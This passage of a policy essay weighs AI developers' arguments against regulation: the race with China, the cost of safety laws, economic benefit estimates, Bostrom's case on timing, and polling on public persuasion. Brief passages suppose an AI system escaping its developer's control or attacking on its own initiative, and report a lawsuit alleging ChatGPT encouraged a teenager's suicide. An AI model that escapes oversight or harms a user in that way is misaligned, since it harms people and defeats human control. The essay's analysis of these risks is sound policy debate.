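Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. He put the testing at about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests and bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for rules that safety campaigners were likely to seek next. He estimated that the combined 2 percent would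 reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, losing 2 percent of it would set the United States back about three days. Even if Alexander has underestimated the burden tenfold, the delay would be less than a month. He contrasts this with chip exports, which in one IFP projection would cut the American compute advantage to about twofold. A fall from tenfold to twofold would mean losing seven or eight months on the same scale. Yet Sacks himself pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales.

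People who want speed can reply that the first laws usually lead to more, and that a company waiting for a regulator's approval loses time it can't recover by spending more. If AI is accelerating its own development, early delays also lead to larger ones later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). These are serious objections to a slow licensing agency or a long pause, but weak reasons to oppose a law that makes companies publish a safety policy.

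Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, whose effects on competitiveness have generally been small. That research suggests regulation need not ruin an industry, but AI rules could still make companies somewhat less competitive. Abiri's security argument is stronger. A deregulated lab that builds a dangerous system a few months early gains little if a rival soon has the same system, especially if terrorists can use it too.

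Some safety rules may even protect America's lead. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they guard their models against theft, and a spy who stole a finished model could erase that lead at once. Dorsey (2025) argues in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that Americans will not use AI they distrust. She cites a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, considered AI more beneficial than harmful. If China's strategy is to put AI to use faster, as Alexander believes, distrust may slow the United States down more than safety tests do.

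### How much of a lead is enough?

Amodei told ChinaTalk in an interview that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct", but later, in September 2026, he called for slowing down anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". By pacing he means slowing how fast AI's capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

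He reconciles the two positions by arguing that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. If they slow down by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through tighter chip controls and stronger measures against distillation. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian states where feasible. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognises how hard it would be to verify that those states were complying.

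Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If China keeps its full pace, a 6.5-month US lead allows a delay of only 6.5 months before China catches up. If half of China's pace depends on following US labs, those labs could run at half speed for 26 months before China caught up, which would be a delay of 13 months. His plan therefore depends either on China slowing when America does or on a much larger lead.

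Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to slow down.

Qian thinks part of the problem is that people keep finding new reasons to believe China is about to win. Whatever tests of AI models show, people can still suspect a hidden advantage. They point to China's engineers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. They also cite electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but extra power cannot replace missing chips.

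Prominent Americans' accounts of how far China lags in AI are hard to reconcile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is "trailing substantially", while Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips there, has called it "nanoseconds behind". Supporters of pacing could instead specify how large a lead the United States needs before it slows down. To delay for six months without falling behind, it would need a lead of at least six months if China kept its full pace, or three months if half of China's pace depended on following the United States, plus a margin for error. If officials wrote down the required lead in advance, it would be harder to raise it whenever the United States reached it.

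Chinese commentators saw Amodei's plan as another attempt to hold their country back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several who believe that the American companies calling for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one both want to contain China. Telecom expert Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

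The views of experts chosen by a state newspaper are poor evidence of what Beijing would do if American labs slowed down. But their suspicion is understandable, since Amodei proposed tighter controls on China in the same essay where he hoped it would eventually cooperate. The controls that would give American labs more time to work on safety may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China.

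### Does winning protect the winner?

Even people who distrust American companies have good reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship rule forever. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

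Aschenbrenner's answer to the risk of losing control of AI was for the United States to win the race by a wide margin. It could then "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe and negotiate rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before it fell hopelessly behind, and that a government in a hurry to dominate might never use its lead for safety. The second worry is reasonable, since people who say every month counts rarely say when they would accept a delay.

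The risk also depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. Amodei (2026) made this point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. A careful developer might therefore make the world safer by staying ahead of a careless one. This supports having a lead and using it, but doesn't justify refusing precautions that would shorten it only slightly.

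If developers cannot control superintelligence, it matters little which country builds it first, because a system that escaped from a lab in California would endanger Americans as much as one that escaped in Beijing. Arbel and Tokson call building it before anyone knows how to make it safe "collective suicide with extra steps". If developers can control it, hurrying is less dangerous and the case for speed is stronger, especially if the leading country gains lasting power. Amadori and colleagues find that the question of control is the main divide between experts who fear extinction and those who expect one country to dominate, since both groups expect rapid progress. An executive who warns that AI could escape human control cannot use that warning as a reason to hurry, unless he means to spend the time gained on safety. He can still argue that China would misuse AI it could control.

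## How do AI developers argue from economic growth and beneficial uses?

AI developers also answer the charge of recklessness with the benefits argument, which does not depend on the race with China. They claim that restraint is itself harmful because it would hold back AI's cures, economic growth and other uses. Peabody made a similar appeal on behalf of people without electricity, but coal plants already worked, whereas most of the goods that AI developers promise do not exist yet.

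### Cures, jobs and a charge of murder

Dario Amodei gave one of the fullest accounts of AI's potential benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, once it amounted to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He estimated that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. He argued that the same few researchers often make these discoveries, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei concluded that more intelligence would greatly speed up progress, but that the time needed to grow cells and run trials would limit the gains.

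He wrote that he focuses on risks because they are all that stands in the way of this future, and he did not present its benefits as a reason to drop precautions. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that came to write most of the code at major AI companies within four years.

Marc Andreessen made no such allowance for risk in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This turns the charge of recklessness against the people who want to slow AI down. A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen's claim covers "any" deceleration, but a rule about testing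 the most powerful models would hardly affect a program that reads X-rays.

Andreessen also cited the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. If that holds for AI, the public gains far more from it than developers do, which is a good reply to people who think developers are driven only by greed. But the figure covers only how a technology's benefits are shared, and the public can also bear most of the harm.

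Business groups usually make a more modest case about national prosperity. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warns that applying Colorado's AI law nationwide could mean 92,000 fewer jobs, about 0.06 percent of American employment. The Chamber drew on the methods of the Common Sense Institute, a free-market think tank that expected the law to lead to 40,000 fewer jobs in Colorado alone. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so the same rate of loss nationwide would be more than two million jobs. The two estimates used related methods but imply rates of job loss more than 20 times apart, so neither is a good guide to policy.

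### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, Congress was considering using the annual defence bill to override state AI laws. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The CCIA, a trade group for big technology companies, had earlier invoked China to argue against antitrust bills.

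CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) divides the savings into two parts. The smaller is $39 billion from cheaper contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He cites CCIA's own research that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and assumes that preemption would increase adoption by 20 percent. Multiplied together, these figures give a 3 percent productivity gain, which he expects contractors to pass on in full through lower prices.

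The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He spreads the growth over the decade and multiplies it by 17.3 percent, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects.

But the forecast covers everything that generative AI will add to the economy. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, as if state laws would otherwise prevent AI from adding anything. If he had used the 20 percent from his calculation about contracts, which is itself a guess, the extra tax revenue would have been about $112 billion instead of $561 billion.

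Knowledge at Wharton reported that Penn Wharton, Wagener's source, estimated that AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, less than Wagener expected from one law. Penn Wharton also called such projections premature.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the savings at no more than $269 billion. The total more than doubled mainly because the second version compounded each year's growth, which is reasonable. Neither version measured how much any state law had slowed the use of AI. A year later CCIA was still arguing for preemption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the $600 billion figure was based on the group's own assumptions.

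AI may still do a lot for public finances. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale team's estimate that rapid AI-driven growth would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a tenth of that year's expected deficit, while slow growth would change little. According to Reason (2026), a boom like that of the late 1990s could bring in $834 billion a year by 2036, about a fifth of the deficit it projects. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree", partly because the government might also have to support workers who lose their jobs. These estimates give no reason to think that state laws would prevent such gains.

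### Selling data centres in Kansas

Build American AI, the nonprofit behind the "Team USA" videos, also argues that AI brings prosperity. When the nonprofit started, the heads of Leading the Future said that Build American AI would highlight "the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

In August 2026 an AI advocacy group announced a campaign in favour of data centres, which had become unpopular in many places. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that the group had about $50 million in cash and would start with advertising, research and local organising in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It planned to expand as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027, and it set up a super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who agreed with it.

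The campaign argued that the United States should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. Build American AI praised Texas for making data centres pay for the infrastructure they use, even though the state's governor had paused new grid approvals pending an audit. Georgia, another of its model states, gives data centres tax exemptions, which reduce the revenue supporters promise.

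Residents can check these promises against their electricity bills and their town's budget, whereas nobody can yet check a prediction of a cure in ten years. But the campaign answers complaints about local costs, not the charge of recklessness, since a company could pay all of a data centre's costs and still use it to train a dangerous model.

### What has AI delivered so far?

The evidence in medicine is promising but early. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, and regulators normally want much larger trials before they approve a drug.

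AI speeds up some tasks at work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour.

The effect on companies' earnings is less clear. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, only 39 percent of respondents reported any effect on their company's earnings, and most of those put it at less than 5 percent. Businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology, so profits may come later. According to Knowledge at Wharton, most comparable technologies, such as the PC and the internet, reached only 40 to 50 percent of workers in their first decade, though generative AI seemed to be spreading faster in 2024.

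This evidence suggests that new abilities take a while to help anyone, so delaying their development may do less harm than it seems to. It doesn't refute Amodei, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when AI is far more powerful.

### What would a year's delay cost?

Andreessen gave no figures, but simple arithmetic can show how much a delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction to save more lives than it lost. Suppose that if advanced AI is postponed by a year, 5 million people die whom it would have saved. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 5 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths, the threshold would rise to about 0.7 points.

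People who disagree about delay often disagree about the size of the risk. If the risk of extinction is only one in 10,000, removing it completely would save 820,000 lives on average, too few to justify losing 5 million. If the risk is 10 percent, a year's delay that removed a tenth of it would save 82 million lives on average, which would justify losing even the 60 million. An executive who publicly warns of a serious chance of catastrophe can't easily argue that a year's delay would lose too many lives, unless he thinks it would do little for safety.

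The calculation ignores everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Counting them would make even a tiny reduction in risk worth a long delay. It also treats all deaths alike. If the 5 million would each have gained 20 years, while the average person alive has 40 years left, the break-even point falls by half, to about 0.03 percentage points. But the calculation also omits reasons against delay, including the poverty and illness that AI might relieve without saving a life, and the chance that a less careful developer would take the lead.

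Many people also think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A developer that risks strangers' lives to cure other people's diseases needs more justification than benefits that outweigh the harms, because the strangers never agreed to the risk.

### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, but he has also made a careful case for limiting delay in building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

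He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would then give people more years on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. By this measure, any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent.

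The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject. Bostrom could reply that a risk everyone shares is fairer than a massacre, but most people have had no say in whether to take it.

Few of the developers' critics want to wait forever, so his work on timing matters more. Waiting makes AI safer, but 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. For most of the risks he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. The delay should be longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. It should be short when safety improves quickly, because a brief wait achieves most of the gain, or when safety barely improves, because waiting achieves little.

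Bostrom would usually have developers pause after they have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. They could then study the real system and use its test results to decide when to release it. He expects such a pause to last months or a few years. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to armies or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

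Bostrom's results depend on counting only the interests of people alive now. In a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he acknowledged setting aside the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake, along with other important factors. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the position accelerationism and found it "abhorrent". That criticism seems to fit Bostrom's advice about the years before the pause better than it fits the pause itself, which is more than most developers have promised. Jack Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though he added that slowing down near the end might make sense.

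AI's customers might also lose less from a pause than one would expect. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a lab that first works only on safety and then resumes its original research plan. Because the lab's computing power doubles every six months, if it starts a year late it can follow the plan with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

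One version of the plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, although they get none of it for the first two. If safety research is more productive, the smallest loss under such a plan is about 4 percent. Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pacing, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The estimate of customers' losses also leaves out people who die waiting for a cure.

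### Do the benefits need the most dangerous systems?

Many of the promised benefits could come from systems that already exist. CCIA's estimate for federal contracts assumes no further improvement in AI, and Penn Wharton's forecast is mostly about how quickly businesses adopt generative AI. Slowing development of the most advanced models would leave much of that growth intact. AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, is a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins and could not plan a cyberattack.

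Bostrom writes that if a specialised AI system led to an effective treatment for ageing, people could accept a much longer wait for superintelligence, because fewer of them would die in the meantime. He doubts this will happen quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

Amodei replies that he is promising a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new methods. He says critics who think of AI as a tool for analysing data have misunderstood this. AlphaFold could learn from decades of data on protein structures, but many diseases have no comparable data, so somebody has to work out what to measure. That takes general ability, and he cites AlphaFold only as early proof that AI can solve problems that people had failed to solve.

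He may well be right that the largest benefits depend on general ability. But a system that can plan and direct laboratory work could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and one that can run a long project with little supervision is harder to control. Testing before release becomes more important as the benefits depend more on such systems. His reply is a good reason to build them eventually, but it is not evidence that having them a year sooner is worth the added risk.

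### Responsible users

If AI is a tool with many good uses, a developer can blame the bad uses on the people who choose them. In 2024 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, opposed California's SB 1047 by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He wanted laws to regulate how people use the technology rather than the technology itself.

OpenAI has used a similar defence in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In November 2025, OpenAI responded that his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product had caused or contributed to his death. It cited terms that required parental consent for minors and barred users from bypassing safety measures. The cigarette makers had also blamed the customer. But Raine was a minor, and a company that knows teenagers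 use its product can expect some of them to be vulnerable.

The defence is much stronger when an adult uses AI to commit fraud or break into a computer. The criminal chose to do it and deserves most of the blame, though a developer that ignored an obvious danger would share some of it.

Loss of control is different, because the harm comes from the system acting against people's intentions. A user who gives an AI agent an ordinary task has not chosen an attack that the agent carries out on its own initiative. A system that escaped its developer's control during training might not have any users yet, and only the people who built it would have made choices about it.

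## What happens when these arguments are tested on the public?

AI companies and their critics often quote polls in which the public agrees with them. A poll can show how many people hold an opinion, but it usually can't show whether an argument persuaded them to hold it.

### What each kind of test can show

If an ordinary poll's sample resembles the population, the result is a fair estimate of how people would answer that question, worded that way, at that time. A forced choice makes people pick one of two positions, often with a drawback attached to each. This is useful because nearly everyone wants both safety and prosperity when they don't have to give up some of either. But the pollster chooses the options, and can make almost any policy look popular by pairing it with a bad enough alternative.

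In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, and often discuss it afterwards in a focus group. Political campaigns use dial tests to find out which lines listeners like and which they don't believe. But a listener may turn the dial up either because a line persuaded her or because she already agreed with it.

A randomized experiment can tell these apart, so it is the only one of the four that measures persuasion. Researchers choose at random who reads the argument, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the argument caused the difference.

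Even a good experiment can exaggerate an argument's power if people hear only one side. In a 2007 study, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. Two arguments of similar strength often offset each other, leaving people's opinions close to what they would have been if they had heard neither. Repeating a weak argument did little to help it, and hearing it alongside a strong opposing one could even push people toward the other side. In a later study, Chong and Druckman found that when the two sides' messages came weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the first had faded.

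### Oil advertisements and cigarette makers' advice to teenagers

Experiments on energy partly confirm this. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2013 that arguments for clean energy lost their effect on Americans who also read a counter-argument.

In a 2016 study, Aaron McCright and colleagues had nearly 1,600 American adults read invented news articles that argued for action on climate change on grounds of economic opportunity, national security, public health or Christian stewardship. Some of the articles also included a passage denying that humans were changing the climate. The four arguments for action had little or no effect. The denial reduced people's belief in climate change and their support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. The study is evidence that manufactured doubt can sway the public, but it didn't test arguments that justify the harm.

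ExxonMobil's advertising comes closer to such a justification. In an experiment published in 2025, Michelle Amazeen and colleagues used roughly a thousand American participants to test an advertisement that the company had run in the style of a *New York Times* article, presenting itself as a pioneer of cleaner fuel. A warning beforehand about misleading fossil fuel advertising made readers less likely to believe the advertisement's claims, and a disclosure label helped them recognise that it was an advertisement. This suggests that people more readily doubt claims about a company's good works when they know the company is making them, which helps explain why industries often prefer to have others speak for them.

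The complaint that other countries will not do their share may be less persuasive to the public than to the US Senate. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer ran survey experiments in the United States and China and concluded in 2019 that other countries' failure to keep their promises was unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris Agreement. None of these experiments tested the argument from energy poverty.

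Cigarette makers tested the freedom-of-choice defence on mock jurors in the 1980s, but for their own use. The closest published experiment tested their campaigns against youth smoking, which presented smoking as a decision for adults. Lisa Henriksen and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned more than 800 teenagers to watch advertisements by Philip Morris, by its competitor Lorillard, by an anti-smoking foundation, or about drunk driving. The companies' advertisements did not change how many teenagers intended to smoke, but they gave the teenagers a better opinion of tobacco companies. The researchers did not test whether the teenagers would blame a smoker for his cancer.

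### Good news about AI

For AI, the benefits argument has the best experimental evidence. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, some read that it uses as much energy as whole nations, and some read no message. The messages came from either a scientist or a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

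On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news raised people's belief that AI helps the environment by about 21 points, and the bad news lowered it by 29. The effects on support for policy were much smaller. The good news lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points, from an average of about 42 among people who had read nothing, and the bad news raised it by 5.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is thin. If the good news had no effect, chance would produce a drop that large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent. The journalist's version lowered support by 6 points, which did meet that standard.

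The good news was better at winning support for subsidies, raising support for government help with AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. People can evidently believe that AI is useful, want the government to subsidize it, and still want rules for the companies that make it.

The negative message also did more to change people's wider views of AI. People who read the negative message about AI's energy use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and less inclined to use it. The positive message changed neither, although it made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the positive message was mostly about energy use in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general.

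*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested the economic version of the benefits argument on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either a statement by one of three fictitious politicians or no statement. An optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. A pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third combined the two messages.

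Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed that share.

| Statement | Change in the share wanting intervention |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |

The separate effects of optimism and pessimism add up to 4.1 points, almost the same as the effect of the balanced statement. Optimism therefore offset only about two-fifths of the worry. The close match may be partly coincidence, since the balanced politician also promised policies of his own. Still, the result is discouraging for an industry that hopes to answer fears about jobs by promising growth.

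The optimistic statement also reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition about AI by 3 points, from 45 percent, mainly by putting them off a pessimistic petition. This helped the industry, because a company that wants to avoid new laws can benefit from people's indifference as much as from their approval. But the balanced statement discouraged people about as much, and only around 3 percent of all participants went on to sign a petition.

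The effects did not last. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their demand for intervention. An industry that relies on such messages would have to keep repeating them, which would be easier for a well-funded group like Leading the Future than for most of its critics.

People also find some benefits more believable than others, so an AI company would do better to promise medical advances than jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of about 1,300 American adults in two waves, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years, compared with 19 percent for the economy and 12 percent for jobs. Among people who used AI often, 72 percent were optimistic about medical research, compared with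 31 percent of those who had not used it in the past month.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that even among the small group who expected AI's overall impact on the country to be very positive, 43 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Another 53 percent thought it had done about the right amount.

### Would people give up the lead to China?

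Researchers have tested the race argument less. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried an early version on 2,000 American adults. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some participants read a news article in which a White House security official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal from the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

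The official's argument changed people's views very little. Musk's warning reduced support for more investment in military AI by 27 percent. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Because the comparison group had already seen part of the race argument, the experiment may have hidden some of that argument's effect. The experiment also took place four years before ChatGPT's release and measured views on military spending, not on safety rules for companies.

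Pollsters have since asked about safety more directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen on stricter rules than Democrats were, but more Republicans favoured them than opposed them. Swartz gives no percentages for this question.

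Most people still chose the rules when asked to accept the industry's most doubtful premise, that rules could make the country lose its lead. But "potentially" losing a lead sounds mild. The answer might be different if pollsters described China using superior AI to disable American power stations, or if they said that a safety law would delay American companies by three days.

People can want rules and still care about the race with China. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted to keep America's lead in AI and to slow China's progress. An industry group could quote that result accurately and leave out the public's support for rules.

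*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article, reported a similar ranking. The poll was commissioned by a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists who want protection from AI companies that use their work. More people supported safety rules and copyright than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But people can consider both important, and the ranking does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

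A study with no obvious sponsor offers similar evidence. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices.

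Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often. That gap was about four times as large as for either of the other two features, and the United States was among the countries where the preference was strongest. The preference was just as clear for AI in warfare as in the workplace, although one would expect fear of a rival to matter most in warfare. The result in China was in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg measured people's existing preferences and did not try to change their minds, so a good argument about China might still reduce the gap.

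Only 5 percent of people told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", while 43 percent expected a negative one and 30 percent were unsure. This result is probably less damaging to the race argument than it looks, because people could answer "negative" if they think AI will make the rivalry more dangerous or if they think China is about to win. Those who think China is about to win may want American companies to hurry.

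### How the question shapes the answer

In every forced choice reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the option with safety rules won. The institute, a think tank that favours binding rules for advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. The first row of the table contains the argument that AI is a tool and its users are to blame for misuse.

| Option that won | Option that lost | Result |
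|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal activity | 78 to 8 percent |
| Mandatory safety standards | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66 to 21 percent |
| The same temporary ban | No regulation | 63 to 17 percent |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65 to 22 percent |
| Standards led by government | Standards led by companies | 62 to 24 percent |

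The 78 to 8 result suggests that very few people think the user's guilt is a reason to have no rules for the developer. The question offered a choice between no regulation and standards meant to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The result doesn't show that people excuse the user, because a voter who blames a fraudster for his fraud could still choose the standards. Few companies openly ask for no regulation, so the question tested a more extreme position than most of them defend. The smaller majorities against voluntary review and company-led standards are more relevant to what companies usually propose.

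Voters' support for banning a local data centre depended on the alternative. When the only other choice was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety rules and job protections, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent accepted the data centre. This suggests that the industry could win over some opponents by accepting rules.

The AI industry faces growing opposition to data centres. Between early spring and early summer 2026, the share of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. Most participants answered both times, so the change cannot simply be the result of asking different people. The industry's campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin started in August, after both surveys.

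Questions without an alternative tend to produce even larger majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and this one included no drawbacks. When the institute asked whether people supported national security tests for the most capable models, 59 percent said yes, which is still a clear majority but 23 points lower.

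Surveys on whether federal law should replace state AI laws can support either side, depending on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent the states, and the rest were unsure. A company that wants preemption could cite this as support for a single set of national rules. But when the AI Policy Institute asked about state laws directly, only 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20 percent would let them act indefinitely.

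These results are compatible, because many people want Congress to regulate AI but don't want the states to stop regulating it before Congress acts. Nor does a preference for federal rules mean that people want weak ones, since 65 percent of people in the same Annenberg survey thought government had done too little.

The AI Policy Institute's 66 to 21 result against a ban is good news for developers. Most voters apparently want companies to keep building AI under rules, so the industry may sound more reasonable the more its critics demand a complete halt.

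### A break-in that made the danger credible

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and it also tested a "techno-optimistic" script opposing such rules.

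The optimistic script did badly. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. It seems that a company can easily promise too much, even though most Americans expect AI to help medical research.

The safety script tested in July cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Critics of the industry often treat such warnings as a damaging admission, but the conservatives' reaction suggests that part of the public discounts them.

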